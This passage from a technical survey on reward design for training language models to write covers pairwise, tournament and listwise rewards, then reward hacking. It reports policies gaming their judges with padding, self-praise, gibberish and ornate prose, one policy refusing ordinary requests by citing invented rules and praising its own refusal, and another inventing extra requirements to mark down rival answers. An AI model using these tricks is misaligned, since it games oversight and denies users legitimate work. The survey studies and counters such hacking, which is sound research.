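The pairwise system does better on Jia and colleagues' own test set, but the scalar system does better on WritingBench. They reject the 8.87 because that policy's answers had become largely unreadable gibberish, which WritingBench did not penalise, but they raise no such objection to the 8.77. Their own test set isn't neutral either, because the scores come from a reward model they trained on preferences for its 211 prompts. They report that this model's scores correlate strongly with human judgements.

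Human readers compared only the fine-tuned versions, so they did not test the larger difference between 3.84 and 2.83. On 166 prompts, Writing-R1 beat the model it started from 47 times, lost 13 times and tied 106 times, which is a clear improvement. Against the policy trained with the scalar reward model, it won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times. If the two policies were equally likely to win each of the 46 untied comparisons, a split at least this uneven would occur almost one time in five.

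The lengths of the answers are easier to interpret because they don't depend on a judge. Writing-Zero's answers averaged 1,292 in length, including 58 (about 4%) devoted to explaining or praising the answer itself. For the scalar-trained counterpart, the figures were 1,872 and 417 (about 22%). The fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning, averaged 1,251 and 125.

None of these results isolates the effect of BRPO, because the judge, its training data and the algorithm all changed together. A simple experiment could isolate it by using the scalar reward model to score both a rollout and the randomly chosen reference, then having BRPO award 1 or −1 according to which score is higher. If that system did as well as Writing-Zero, the gains would come from the algorithm and not from the pairwise judge.

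### Ranking the whole group

Comparing each rollout with one reference splits a group into winners and losers but doesn't rank the winners. Comparing every pair of rollouts gives a finer result, since each rollout's reward can be its win rate, the share of the other rollouts it beats. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, which require 56 judge calls if the judge reads each pair in both orders.

Zhang and colleagues tried to get a similar ranking from fewer comparisons by using tournament formats from sport. Their main design is a seeded knockout. The policy writes one text by always choosing the most probable next token, and seven more by sampling at random. The judge compares each of the seven with the first text, which gives every rollout a provisional rank, or seed. The judge then compares the top seed with the bottom seed, the second with the second from bottom, and so on. Winners advance until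 one remains. A rollout's final rank depends on how far it gets, and rollouts eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average score from earlier matches.

Seeding matters because one wrong judgment can knock out a good story. Suppose the judge picks the better of two stories 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The best of eight stories must win three matches in a row to finish first, so it does so only 34% of the time. It loses its first match 30% of the time, which puts it in the bottom half, and training then discourages it. If it were compared with all seven other stories instead, it would lose most of those comparisons only about 13% of the time. Seeding reduces the risk of an early loss by giving the strongest-looking story an easier first opponent.

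A knockout also treats cycles differently. If the judge prefers story A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three stories have equal win rates against one another. A knockout still produces a winner, but which story wins depends on how the bracket is drawn.

Zhang and colleagues tested five formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips. In a Swiss tournament, each round pairs rollouts with the same number of wins, and in double elimination, a rollout drops out after two losses. The last column shows how often the trained model's plans beat those of a strong commercial model, excluding ties.

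| Format | Comparisons for 8 rollouts | Judge calls with both orders | Win rate on travel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| All against one rollout | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout nearly matched the full set of pairs with half the comparisons. But the test had only 250 travel tasks, so a win rate around one third has a sampling error of about three percentage points, and the order of the top three formats is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report 41.8% for the seeded knockout on the same benchmark in their main results. A different training set-up could explain the higher figure, but the nine-point difference is much larger than the 0.4-point gap between the two best formats.

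The results on writing are more relevant here. The team fine-tuned the same base model on 10,000 writing examples and then trained it by reinforcement learning on another 10,000. Its average score over three writing benchmarks was 72.17 after fine-tuning, 73.60 after GRPO with pointwise scores and 80.30 after the seeded knockout. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, reached 73.03 with pointwise scores. The knockout beat GRPO by almost nine points on summarisation tasks, 73.82 against 64.94, but both scored about 79.1 on question answering.

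This is the largest advantage for a comparative reward on writing among these studies, and it has several possible causes. The knockout system and the pointwise baselines used the same judge models and rubrics, but the knockout judge read the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer, while the pointwise judge read only the answer. The knockout also made far more judge calls. Its 28 calls per group would have been enough to score each rollout three or four times, and averaging those scores would have removed some of the noise the method is meant to overcome. Language models also produced all the scores on the three benchmarks.

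All the writing results so far, including those of Lei and colleagues and Jia and colleagues, come from teams at or working with Alibaba. Independent groups have tested similar rewards on other kinds of long text.

### Repeating the tournament

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of an unlucky draw by running several tournaments on the same rollouts. Each tournament shuffles the rollouts, splits them into small groups and asks the judge to pick the winners. A rollout gets a point for each round it wins. Its reward is its total points, rescaled so that the lowest total becomes 0 and the highest 1. The judge picks one rollout out of two in one version and two out of four in another.

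With eight rollouts, a tournament of pairs takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls. Running it four times takes 28 calls, as many as comparing every pair once. A tournament with groups of four takes three calls, though each call is longer.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write research reports using web searches. The table shows its scores on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training data. The row for pointwise scoring shows the average of five variants.

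| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 8 | 11.5 h | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 h | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament of pairs, once | 7 | 59.7 h | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Twice | 14 | 62.9 h | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three times | 21 | 67.8 h | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four times | 28 | 73.1 h | 46.33 | 55.04 |
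| Groups of four, eight times | 24 | not reported | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The number of judge calls is a poor guide to training time. One tournament needs fewer calls than pointwise scoring but took five times as long, perhaps because each call covers two long reports and later rounds can't start until earlier ones finish.

The scores don't improve steadily with more repeats, although each repeat should make the ranking more reliable. Three tournaments did best after one pass and then lost more than four points, while four tournaments started poorly and gained almost nine. Each figure comes from a single training run, so much of this variation could be due to chance.

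Yang and colleagues claim that their best result, 55.09, beats the strongest baseline, which compares all pairs and scores 50.57, by 4.52 points. But GDPO, a pointwise variant that normalises the scores for each criterion separately before adding them up, did slightly better than that baseline, with 50.71. The 55.09 is also the best of ten tournament settings measured on the same benchmark. Those ten average 51.81 after two passes, little more than a point above both baselines.

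The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged the reports during training and in the final test. A policy could therefore score well by learning this judge's particular preferences rather than by writing better reports, and Yang and colleagues' main results don't show which happened. The experiment does show that the way judgements become rewards has a large effect. With the same judge and pointwise scores alone, results ranged from 32.14 to 50.71.

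### Ranking every rollout in one call

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids tournaments by having the judge read the whole group of rollouts at once. The judge receives the prompt, all the rollouts and a principle in plain language, such as a preference for concise writing. It reasons about the rollouts, scores each one and lists them from best to worst. For ten rollouts, this takes one call instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair, and the judge reads each rollout once instead of nine times.

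Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on about 4,000 lists of answers ranked by four large language models. The training penalised the judge more for reversing two answers of very different quality than for reversing two of similar quality. The judge ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly on the team's own benchmark, compared with 73.2% for a version trained on pairs from the same lists. Training on whole lists therefore seems to help a judge learn finer distinctions.

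The benchmark tests whether a judge can follow a stated principle in chat, code, mathematics and safety, not whether it can recognise a good story. The team also used the judge to train a policy with GRPO, but on 2,000 safety prompts, to make it refuse harmful requests more gently.

Long stories would be a harder test, because the judge must process all of them at once. Order effects also become harder to correct, because a developer can try both orders of two texts, but eight texts have 40,320 possible orders.

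### What relative rewards lose

Each comparison within a group adds one win and one loss, so the average win rate is always one half, leaving ties aside. Developers normally watch the average reward to see whether a policy is improving, but here that average stays flat even if the stories get much better or worse. Yang and colleagues use the training reward only to check that the software is working, and track progress with a separate benchmark. Jia and colleagues trained an extra reward model to measure progress.

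A ranking, like a choice between two texts, can't show that all the texts are bad. With ranks alone, a group of eight bad ghost stories looks the same as a group of eight excellent ones. GRPO encourages the best of the bad stories whether it uses ranks or scores, but with scores a developer can see that the group averaged 2 out of 10 and drop the prompt.

A reference text from outside the group restores a standard, but if all eight stories lose to it, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Xie and colleagues found this with their teacher's reports. Their graded scores are a compromise in which a weak report still earns less than a strong one when both lose, and the reference keeps the same meaning from one training step to the next.

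Ranks also discard the size of the differences, which is the loss that concerned Whitfill and Slocum. This helps in the training step, because one extreme score can no longer raise the mean so far that GRPO discourages the second-best story. A developer who suspects that the extreme score is a mistake would therefore prefer ranks, but would want to keep the differences if they trusted the judge's scores.

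## Reward hacking in writing

Scores, ranks and win rates all record a judge's opinion. A policy can therefore raise its reward by writing better stories or by writing stories that the judge overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these possibilities by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

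$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias is the amount the judge adds to the score for features that don't improve the text, such as extra length or a flattering tone. The noise is random error, which averages out over many texts. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while the average true quality stays level or falls.

Suppose a policy's stories have an average quality of 6 before training, and the judge overrates them by 0.2.

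| | True quality | Bias | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.0 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| After real improvement | 7.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| After reward hacking | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.2 |

GRPO uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish the last two cases. Hacking also doesn't require the policy to plan it. If one story in a group happens to end by praising itself and scores slightly higher for it, training makes such endings slightly more common, and over hundreds of steps they can become routine.

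Random errors by the judge only slow the policy's learning and don't cause reward hacking. If nothing in the texts predicts which stories the judge will overrate, the policy can't learn to write that kind. A constant bias makes hacking possible, but the bias alone isn't hacking. For example, a judge that favours long stories will overrate an untrained model's long stories too, but hacking begins only when training makes the stories longer without making them better.

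Differences in taste are harder to separate from hacking, because the formula treats true quality as a single number. If the judge was trained on the choices of readers who love ornate prose, a policy that writes ornate prose is giving those readers what they want, and a critic who dislikes it has different tastes. Researchers can test for hacking by showing the texts to the kind of readers whose choices the judge is supposed to predict. If the judge's scores have risen but those readers like the texts no better than before, the policy has hacked the reward.

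Nobody can measure true quality directly, so experiments use a gold judge in its place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) used a gold judge to label the data for other reward models, used those models to supply the reward, and then scored the policies with the gold judge. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), this work established that scores from the judge used in training keep rising as training goes on, while the gold judge's scores begin to fall.

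Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher reward usually means a better text. Later, the policy writes texts unlike those the reward model was trained on, and surface features start to dominate the score. The researchers consider exploiting surface features the most common kind of reward hacking. They also cite a stricter definition, under which true quality must fall. Neither definition covers a policy whose stories improve a little while the bias grows a lot, even though its rewards would greatly overstate the improvement.

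### Padding, self-praise, gibberish and ornate prose

Padding is the simplest form of reward hacking. A reward model can easily learn to treat length as a sign of quality, as a scalar model did when trained on *LitBench* pairs without length balancing. Li and colleagues' wordy Bradley–Terry policy probably hacked its reward this way, since people rated fewer of its answers highly than they did for the model before training.

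A policy can also add a favourable review of its own work, as the policy that Jia and colleagues trained with a scalar reward did in about 22% of its text. To study such habits one at a time, Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment in which they add a known bias to the reward. One judge scores the text against a rubric. A second judge checks only for a particular feature, such as explicit self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward when the feature is present. The researchers can therefore measure how much of the reward comes from the added bias. The first judge presumably has biases of its own, so its score is only an estimate of quality.

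Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on health questions. Each run rewarded one of four features: certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They then tested the hacked policies on WritingBench.

| Training | Score after instruction-following tasks | Score after health questions |
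|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| No added bias | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Bonus for certain words | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Bonus for a format | 4.0 | no hacking |
| Bonus for blessings | no hacking | 4.0 |

Self-praise lowered the score most, by 0.8 after training on health questions, compared with the run without an added bias. The other two biases made almost no difference after the same training. None of the training prompts asked for stories, so these results show that a habit learned on one kind of task can spoil writing on another, but they don't show how quickly the habit would develop in a policy trained on fiction.

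Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, in which a language model compares each answer with a competing one. The self-praising policy trained on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5 on it, while the policy trained without the added bias scored 8.5. On a test that strictly checks whether answers follow instructions, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 and the other 33.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored some of the same features that the hacked policies had learned to produce.

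Gibberish can also pass more than one judge. Jia and colleagues' scalar reward model encouraged gibberish in one of their policies, and WritingBench's judge, which wasn't used in training, didn't penalise it.

Ornate nonsense is harder to detect because it resembles a style that some readers admire. An AFP report in The Star, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), describes how Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's models rate such writing. Heilig started with a few plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He rewrote them in increasingly far-fetched ways, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality out of 10. He repeated the tests many times.

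The most extreme versions were nearly meaningless. GPT gave a high rating to one that included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found that the models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on. The preference persisted from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower GPT's rating of the argument.

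Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the model to recognise them. If so, a better result on those phrases wouldn't show that GPT had lost the underlying preference.

These tests show only one part of reward hacking, a bias in the judge. Heilig didn't train a policy on the ratings, so the tests don't show that a reward of this kind caused any model's ornate prose. His research had not yet been peer reviewed, and the AFP report mentions no human ratings of the same sentences. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in the work, doubted that people are so different. Some readers probably would be impressed by an obscure sentence. But in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, language-model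 judges preferred reasoning models' stories far more strongly than human readers did, so the two could plausibly differ on style as well.

If developers use such a model as a judge, a policy that happens to write an overwrought sentence will get a higher reward for it, and training will produce more such sentences. Heilig raises a related concern about AI companies using models to judge one another's work, which could pass the preference from one generation of models to the next.

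### When the gold judge is fooled as well

Researchers usually detect hacking by checking whether the gold judge's scores fall while the training judge's rise. Liu and colleagues found a case where this check fails. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It scored answers to a broad mix of instructions on a scale of 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

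The team trained non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, to predict the gold judge's scores directly. It trained reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and then with GRPO to match the scores. The team used each judge to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt. The policies started from three existing models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the team used the gold judge to evaluate them on 1,000 held-out prompts.

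Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, but their scores from the gold judge had fallen. With larger training judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the largest judge didn't prevent the fall.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores also rose, slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000 and then much faster. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that a policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B had stopped doing what users asked, even though the rising scores would count as success on the usual test. The policy refused the request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added an assessment that praised the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. One of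 the refused requests was for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success.

The gold judge accepted the invented rules. Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in early experiments and had already warned against them in the judge's instructions. They revised the instructions several more times, adding rules against this particular trick, but the judge still missed it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the experiment. GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, against 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's section of hard prompts. The policies trained from the other two starting models scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting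 models.

The policy, with 8 billion parameters, received high scores from three judges, two of them much stronger than the one used to train it. Its success on creative writing is a particular problem for research on training models to write, because much of that research uses language models to score the finished policies. A high score from an independent judge is better evidence of good writing than a high reward, but in this case the policy was refusing to write at all.

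A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed texts did not predict the outcome. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement on 738 examples, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' scores from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
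| Reasoning, 4 billion, without imitation | 85.1 | fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, with imitation | 85.9 | rose |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, with imitation | 89.3 | rose |

For the second row, the gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt. The rubrics made the judge more accurate, but the policies still hacked it. A KL penalty didn't stop the policies trained with non-reasoning judges from hacking either.

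The third and fourth rows make the most revealing comparison because their judges differ by less than a point in agreement. The judge in the third row developed its own reasoning through GRPO and never imitated the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues conclude that a training judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. Another explanation is that a judge that imitates this reasoning also inherits its weak points, so the same tricks will work on both. If so, the gold judge's rising scores reflect how similar the two judges had become and are weak evidence of the policy's quality. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the refusals make the second at least as plausible as the first.

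Judges that reasoned longer produced policies with higher gold scores. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens before their verdict led to more severe ordinary hacking than judges that wrote about 200, and both generally produced lower-scoring policies than judges that wrote nearly 1,000. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judges also led to ordinary hacking, but less than non-reasoning judges of the same size.

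Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairwise judges. Two judges with 8 billion parameters learned to pick the better of two answers. They matched the gold judge's choice 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Each rollout's reward was its win rate against the other seven in its group. Training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

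As before, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge hacked it severely, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well against GPT-4o in the gold judge's comparisons. The second policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing section and 86.2% on its hard prompts. Without the benchmark's style correction, it won more than 95% of the time on both.

Again, the policy had learned to mislead the judge. Its outputs included false signs that the text had ended and repeated praise of its own answer. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that only its own answer had been written to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and marked the other answer down for missing them. This tactic depends on the judge seeing two answers together, which may explain why the pairwise policy did so much better on hard prompts than the pointwise one. But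 the two training judges also differed in size, so the format may not be the whole reason.

Reading texts side by side did not protect against reward hacking in this experiment. It changed which tricks worked, and invented requirements became useful because they could count against the competing text. The training prompts covered many kinds of request, so the experiment doesn't show how often a policy trained only on stories would learn the same tactics.

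### Which weakness a policy exploits first

Most judges have several weaknesses, and training won't necessarily find the worst one first. A trick can spread only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure. With *N* rollouts per training step,

$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

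This is the expected number of times per step that the trick earns a reward at the start of training. The figures below, for two tricks in a step of 256 rollouts, are invented.

| Trick | Share of rollouts | Share the judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending with self-praise | 4% | 30% | 3.1 |
| Gibberish | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

The judge is three times as likely to accept gibberish as self-praise, but the policy is much more likely to produce self-praise, so training will probably reinforce self-praise first.

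Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics, where a program could check which answers were correct. Seven language models judged whether an answer matched a reference. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test included 14 tricks, among them random characters, a bare claim that the answer was correct, and a single punctuation mark. Some judges were easy to fool. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone opening bracket as the right answer to 84.7% of the problems. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of the problems.

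An ordinary policy produced these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for training to pick up. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on data in which each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They varied these shares between runs so that the tricks the judge accepted most weren't always the ones the policy produced most. They then measured how often the judge accepted each trick and how often the policy produced it, and recorded each trick's exposure before reinforcement learning began.

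The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the trick that had the highest exposure. Ranking the tricks by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that trick in 6 of these runs, and ranking them by the policy's production rate alone would have identified it in 2. The policy did not exploit any trick with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began.

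Acceptance alone was better at predicting which tricks would ever be exploited than which would be exploited first. Given a random exploited trick and a random unexploited one from the core runs, acceptance ranks the exploited one higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 97% for exposure. Exposure's advantage is mainly in predicting which trick comes first.

In six further runs, the researchers put only two tricks into the fine-tuning data, making up about 3 to 4% of it, and chose them so that one factor would predict the wrong winner. In one setting, the judge accepted one trick 61% of the time and the other 90%, but the policy produced the first several times as often, and the first won. Exposure, meaning how often the policy produced a trick, predicted the winner in all six runs. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one trick by rule, and exposure correctly predicted which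 remaining trick would come first in three of them.

In several runs, the policy later switched from its first trick to one that the judge accepted more often. GRPO rewards a rollout for scoring above its group's average. Once most of the group uses the first trick, that average approaches the trick's acceptance rate, so only a trick with a higher acceptance rate still tends to beat it.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the more vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of the responses. A trick accepted there gets an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems, where these judges accepted nearly two thirds of the responses. Comparisons within a group of stories would work differently, because the average win rate is about half whatever the stories' quality. A trick would have to win more than half of its comparisons to spread.

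Comparing R1-Distill-Verifier with the judge it was fine-tuned from shows again that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier judged the policy's ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The original judge was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it in one of three runs.

The CHERRL experiments fit the exposure account reasonably well. Wang and colleagues gave the same bonus whenever a feature appeared, so differences between the features must come mainly from the policy. On instruction-following tasks, hacking began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. Self-praise was late partly because, early in training, it appeared more often in failed answers than in successful ones, so the reward for good answers discouraged it. The format spread slowly even after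 hacking had begun. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained policy produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

No one has tested whether exposure predicts hacking in writing. Lyu and colleagues used one small policy, planted the tricks beforehand, and used judges that accepted or rejected each answer. A story judge usually gives a graded score, and padding is a matter of degree, so a developer would first have to decide how much padding counts as producing the trick and how much extra reward counts as acceptance.

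If the account carries over, problems should appear in a different order than in mathematics. Language models already write long, ornate or self-congratulatory passages fairly often, so training could reinforce them from the first steps. Models much more rarely happen to invent a rule that forbids the user's request, so training could take longer to reinforce that behavior. This would fit Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which several hundred steps passed before the gold judge's scores began to climb quickly.

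## What makes a reward harder to exploit

A reward is robust if higher scores continue to indicate better writing as the policy optimizes against it. Accuracy on a fixed test set measures how often a judge picks the better of two existing texts, but a policy's texts change during training and may become unlike anything in the test set. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues warns that this accuracy may not match how well a reward works in reinforcement learning.

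Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a reward model that picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with PPO. After one pass through the data, the policy beat the model it had started from in only 0.1% of length-corrected comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, a policy wrote of "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". The win rate that the reward model predicted was close to the actual one early in training, but it became unreliable once it passed about 80%.

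Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, express the problem in numbers. Suppose the policy writes two stories and the judge picks one. Compared with taking either story at random, the average gain in quality is

$$\text{gain} = \text{average quality difference} \times \text{judge's skill}$$

where skill is the judge's chance of picking the better story minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 75% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the judge is right only 40% of the time on the policy's later stories, the gain is −0.02. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small, idealised training step changes quality in proportion to this gain, so at that point training makes the stories worse. The gain also vanishes when the stories become equally good or nearly identical. A test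 set measures the judge's skill on one collection of texts, whereas robustness depends on how that skill changes as the policy changes.

### Changing the judge's training data

Length bias is the easiest weakness to remove from the data. Fein and colleagues deleted pairs of Reddit stories until the longer story won half the time. If the longer story wins 650 of 1,000 pairs, balancing the data means deleting 300 of those 650 pairs, or 30% of the total. The judge then can't improve its accuracy just by picking the longer story. But balancing only removes a bias that the developer has thought of, and only for the lengths in the data. It also didn't make Fein and colleagues' judge reliable on machine-written stories.

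Developers can also train the judge on known bad outputs, labelled as bad. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this after a training run collapsed. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, had to decide whether an answer matched a reference solution. The policy had learned to write only an opening such as "Thought process:", which the judge often accepted. To train a better judge, the researchers started with 160,000 ordinary examples. They then had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the questions again, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and added these fragments to the training data, all labelled as wrong.

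On a set of general reasoning questions, "Thought process:" fooled the original judge 68.3% of the time. It fooled a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on only the ordinary examples 10.9% of the time, and one also trained on the fragments 2.0% of the time. Judging by its agreement with people, the added examples didn't make the judge reject good answers more often. However, a lone comma still fooled a 32-billion-parameter version 5.1% of the time.

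These tricks are easy to label because they have no content. A padded story is still a story, so a developer would need subtler examples, such as pairs that show the same story with and without the padding. The judge would also learn only about tricks that somebody had already found.

In adversarial training, one model looks for texts that the judge gets wrong, and the judge trains on them. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Chinese greetings. The first came from a reward model trained on preference data that language-model agents had selected. The second came from a language-model judge guided by written principles, which the team improved through adversarial training and a step in which the system reviews its mistakes. Both rewards improved the greetings, but the second produced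 better ones with less human labelling. This is only indirect evidence that adversarial training makes a reward harder to exploit, because the two judges also differ in other ways and a short greeting leaves less room for padding than a story does.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Adv-RM, a method that searches for texts on which several reward models disagree and retrains on them. The experiments used programming tasks in which a policy can cheat, for example by writing the expected test results into its code. Llama 3.1 8B cheated 3.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 56.9% after training with an ordinary reward model and 36.4% after training with Adv-RM. The paper attributes the remaining cheating to biases that the reward models share because they learned from the same data. Such models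 overrate the same texts, so a search for disagreement misses those texts.

### Fixing the criteria and taking several votes

A generative judge's scoring criteria can be biased if it reads an answer before writing them. For example, after reading a letter that ends by praising its own sincerity, the judge may write criteria that reward openly stated sincerity. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* calls this principle drift and proposes IP-GRM, in which the judge writes its criteria from the prompt alone and then scores each answer against them. The project includes a 16-billion-parameter judge, trained on about 8,000 examples of criteria and judgements, and an 8-billion-parameter creative-writing model trained with GRPO on the judge's rewards. The paper reports steadier training, a judge that is harder to fool and better creative writing.

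A judge that fixes its criteria before reading the texts is plausibly harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues' pairwise policy restated the user's request with extra requirements that only its own answer met. A judge with fixed criteria would have less reason to adopt those requirements. Jia and colleagues' judge, by contrast, writes some of its principles after seeing both texts. Fixing the criteria also holds all the stories in a group to the same standard.

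*Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* addresses when the judge writes its criteria, but the timing doesn't guarantee that the criteria are good. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) tested whether such principles help at all. Judges' verdicts barely improved when they used principles they had written themselves, but improved more with principles selected because they had led to correct verdicts. The selected principles raised one judge's score on difficult chat pairs from 64.0 to 68.0 and another's from 75.9 to 77.8. However, selecting them required known correct verdicts, which a judge of new stories doesn't have. Rubrics also failed to stop hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and criteria written in advance may leave out whatever makes an unexpected story good.

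Sampling several judgements and taking a vote reduces random error. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek unveils new technique for smarter scalable AI reward models* describes how DeepSeek's judge generates several sets of principles and critiques for the same input, and a smaller model filters out the poor ones before the vote.

Taking the majority of several votes from a judge makes a trick less likely to succeed if it usually fails on a single vote, but more likely to succeed if it usually works. If errors are independent and a judge accepts a trick 30% of the time, a majority of nine votes accepts it about 10% of the time. If the judge accepts it 70% of the time, the majority accepts it about 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that neither majority voting nor written reasoning reliably protected their judges, and that both could increase errors. Judging each pair in both orders is also limited,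 since it cancels position bias but not a bias toward ornate prose.

### Changing how scores become rewards

A developer can change the reward model or how the training algorithm uses its scores, instead of improving the judge's data. For example, ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, one that follows length and one that should be independent of it, and training uses only the second.

The evidence for ODIN conflicts. Beigi and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward raised its average answer from 142 to 341 tokens, while training with ODIN raised it to only 192. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, ODIN's answers were the longest, about four times as long as the starting model's and nearly twice as long as those from the ordinary reward, and they won none of the length-adjusted comparisons. The two teams used different models, data and settings, so the cause isn't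 clear. The reward model may have learned to separate length from quality only for answers of ordinary length, and the policy may have moved beyond that range.

Fu and colleagues' own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), keeps the reward model and limits how much a high score can earn. The model that training starts from writes a reference text, the reward model scores it, and the policy's reward is

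$$R = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

A reward is harder to exploit if it is the sigmoid of the rollout's score minus the score of a reference text. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted probability that readers would prefer the rollout to the reference. A rollout that scores the same as the reference earns 0.50, and one that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, but going from 4 points ahead to 8 adds less than 0.02. A policy therefore gains much more from becoming somewhat better than the reference than from finding texts with extreme scores.

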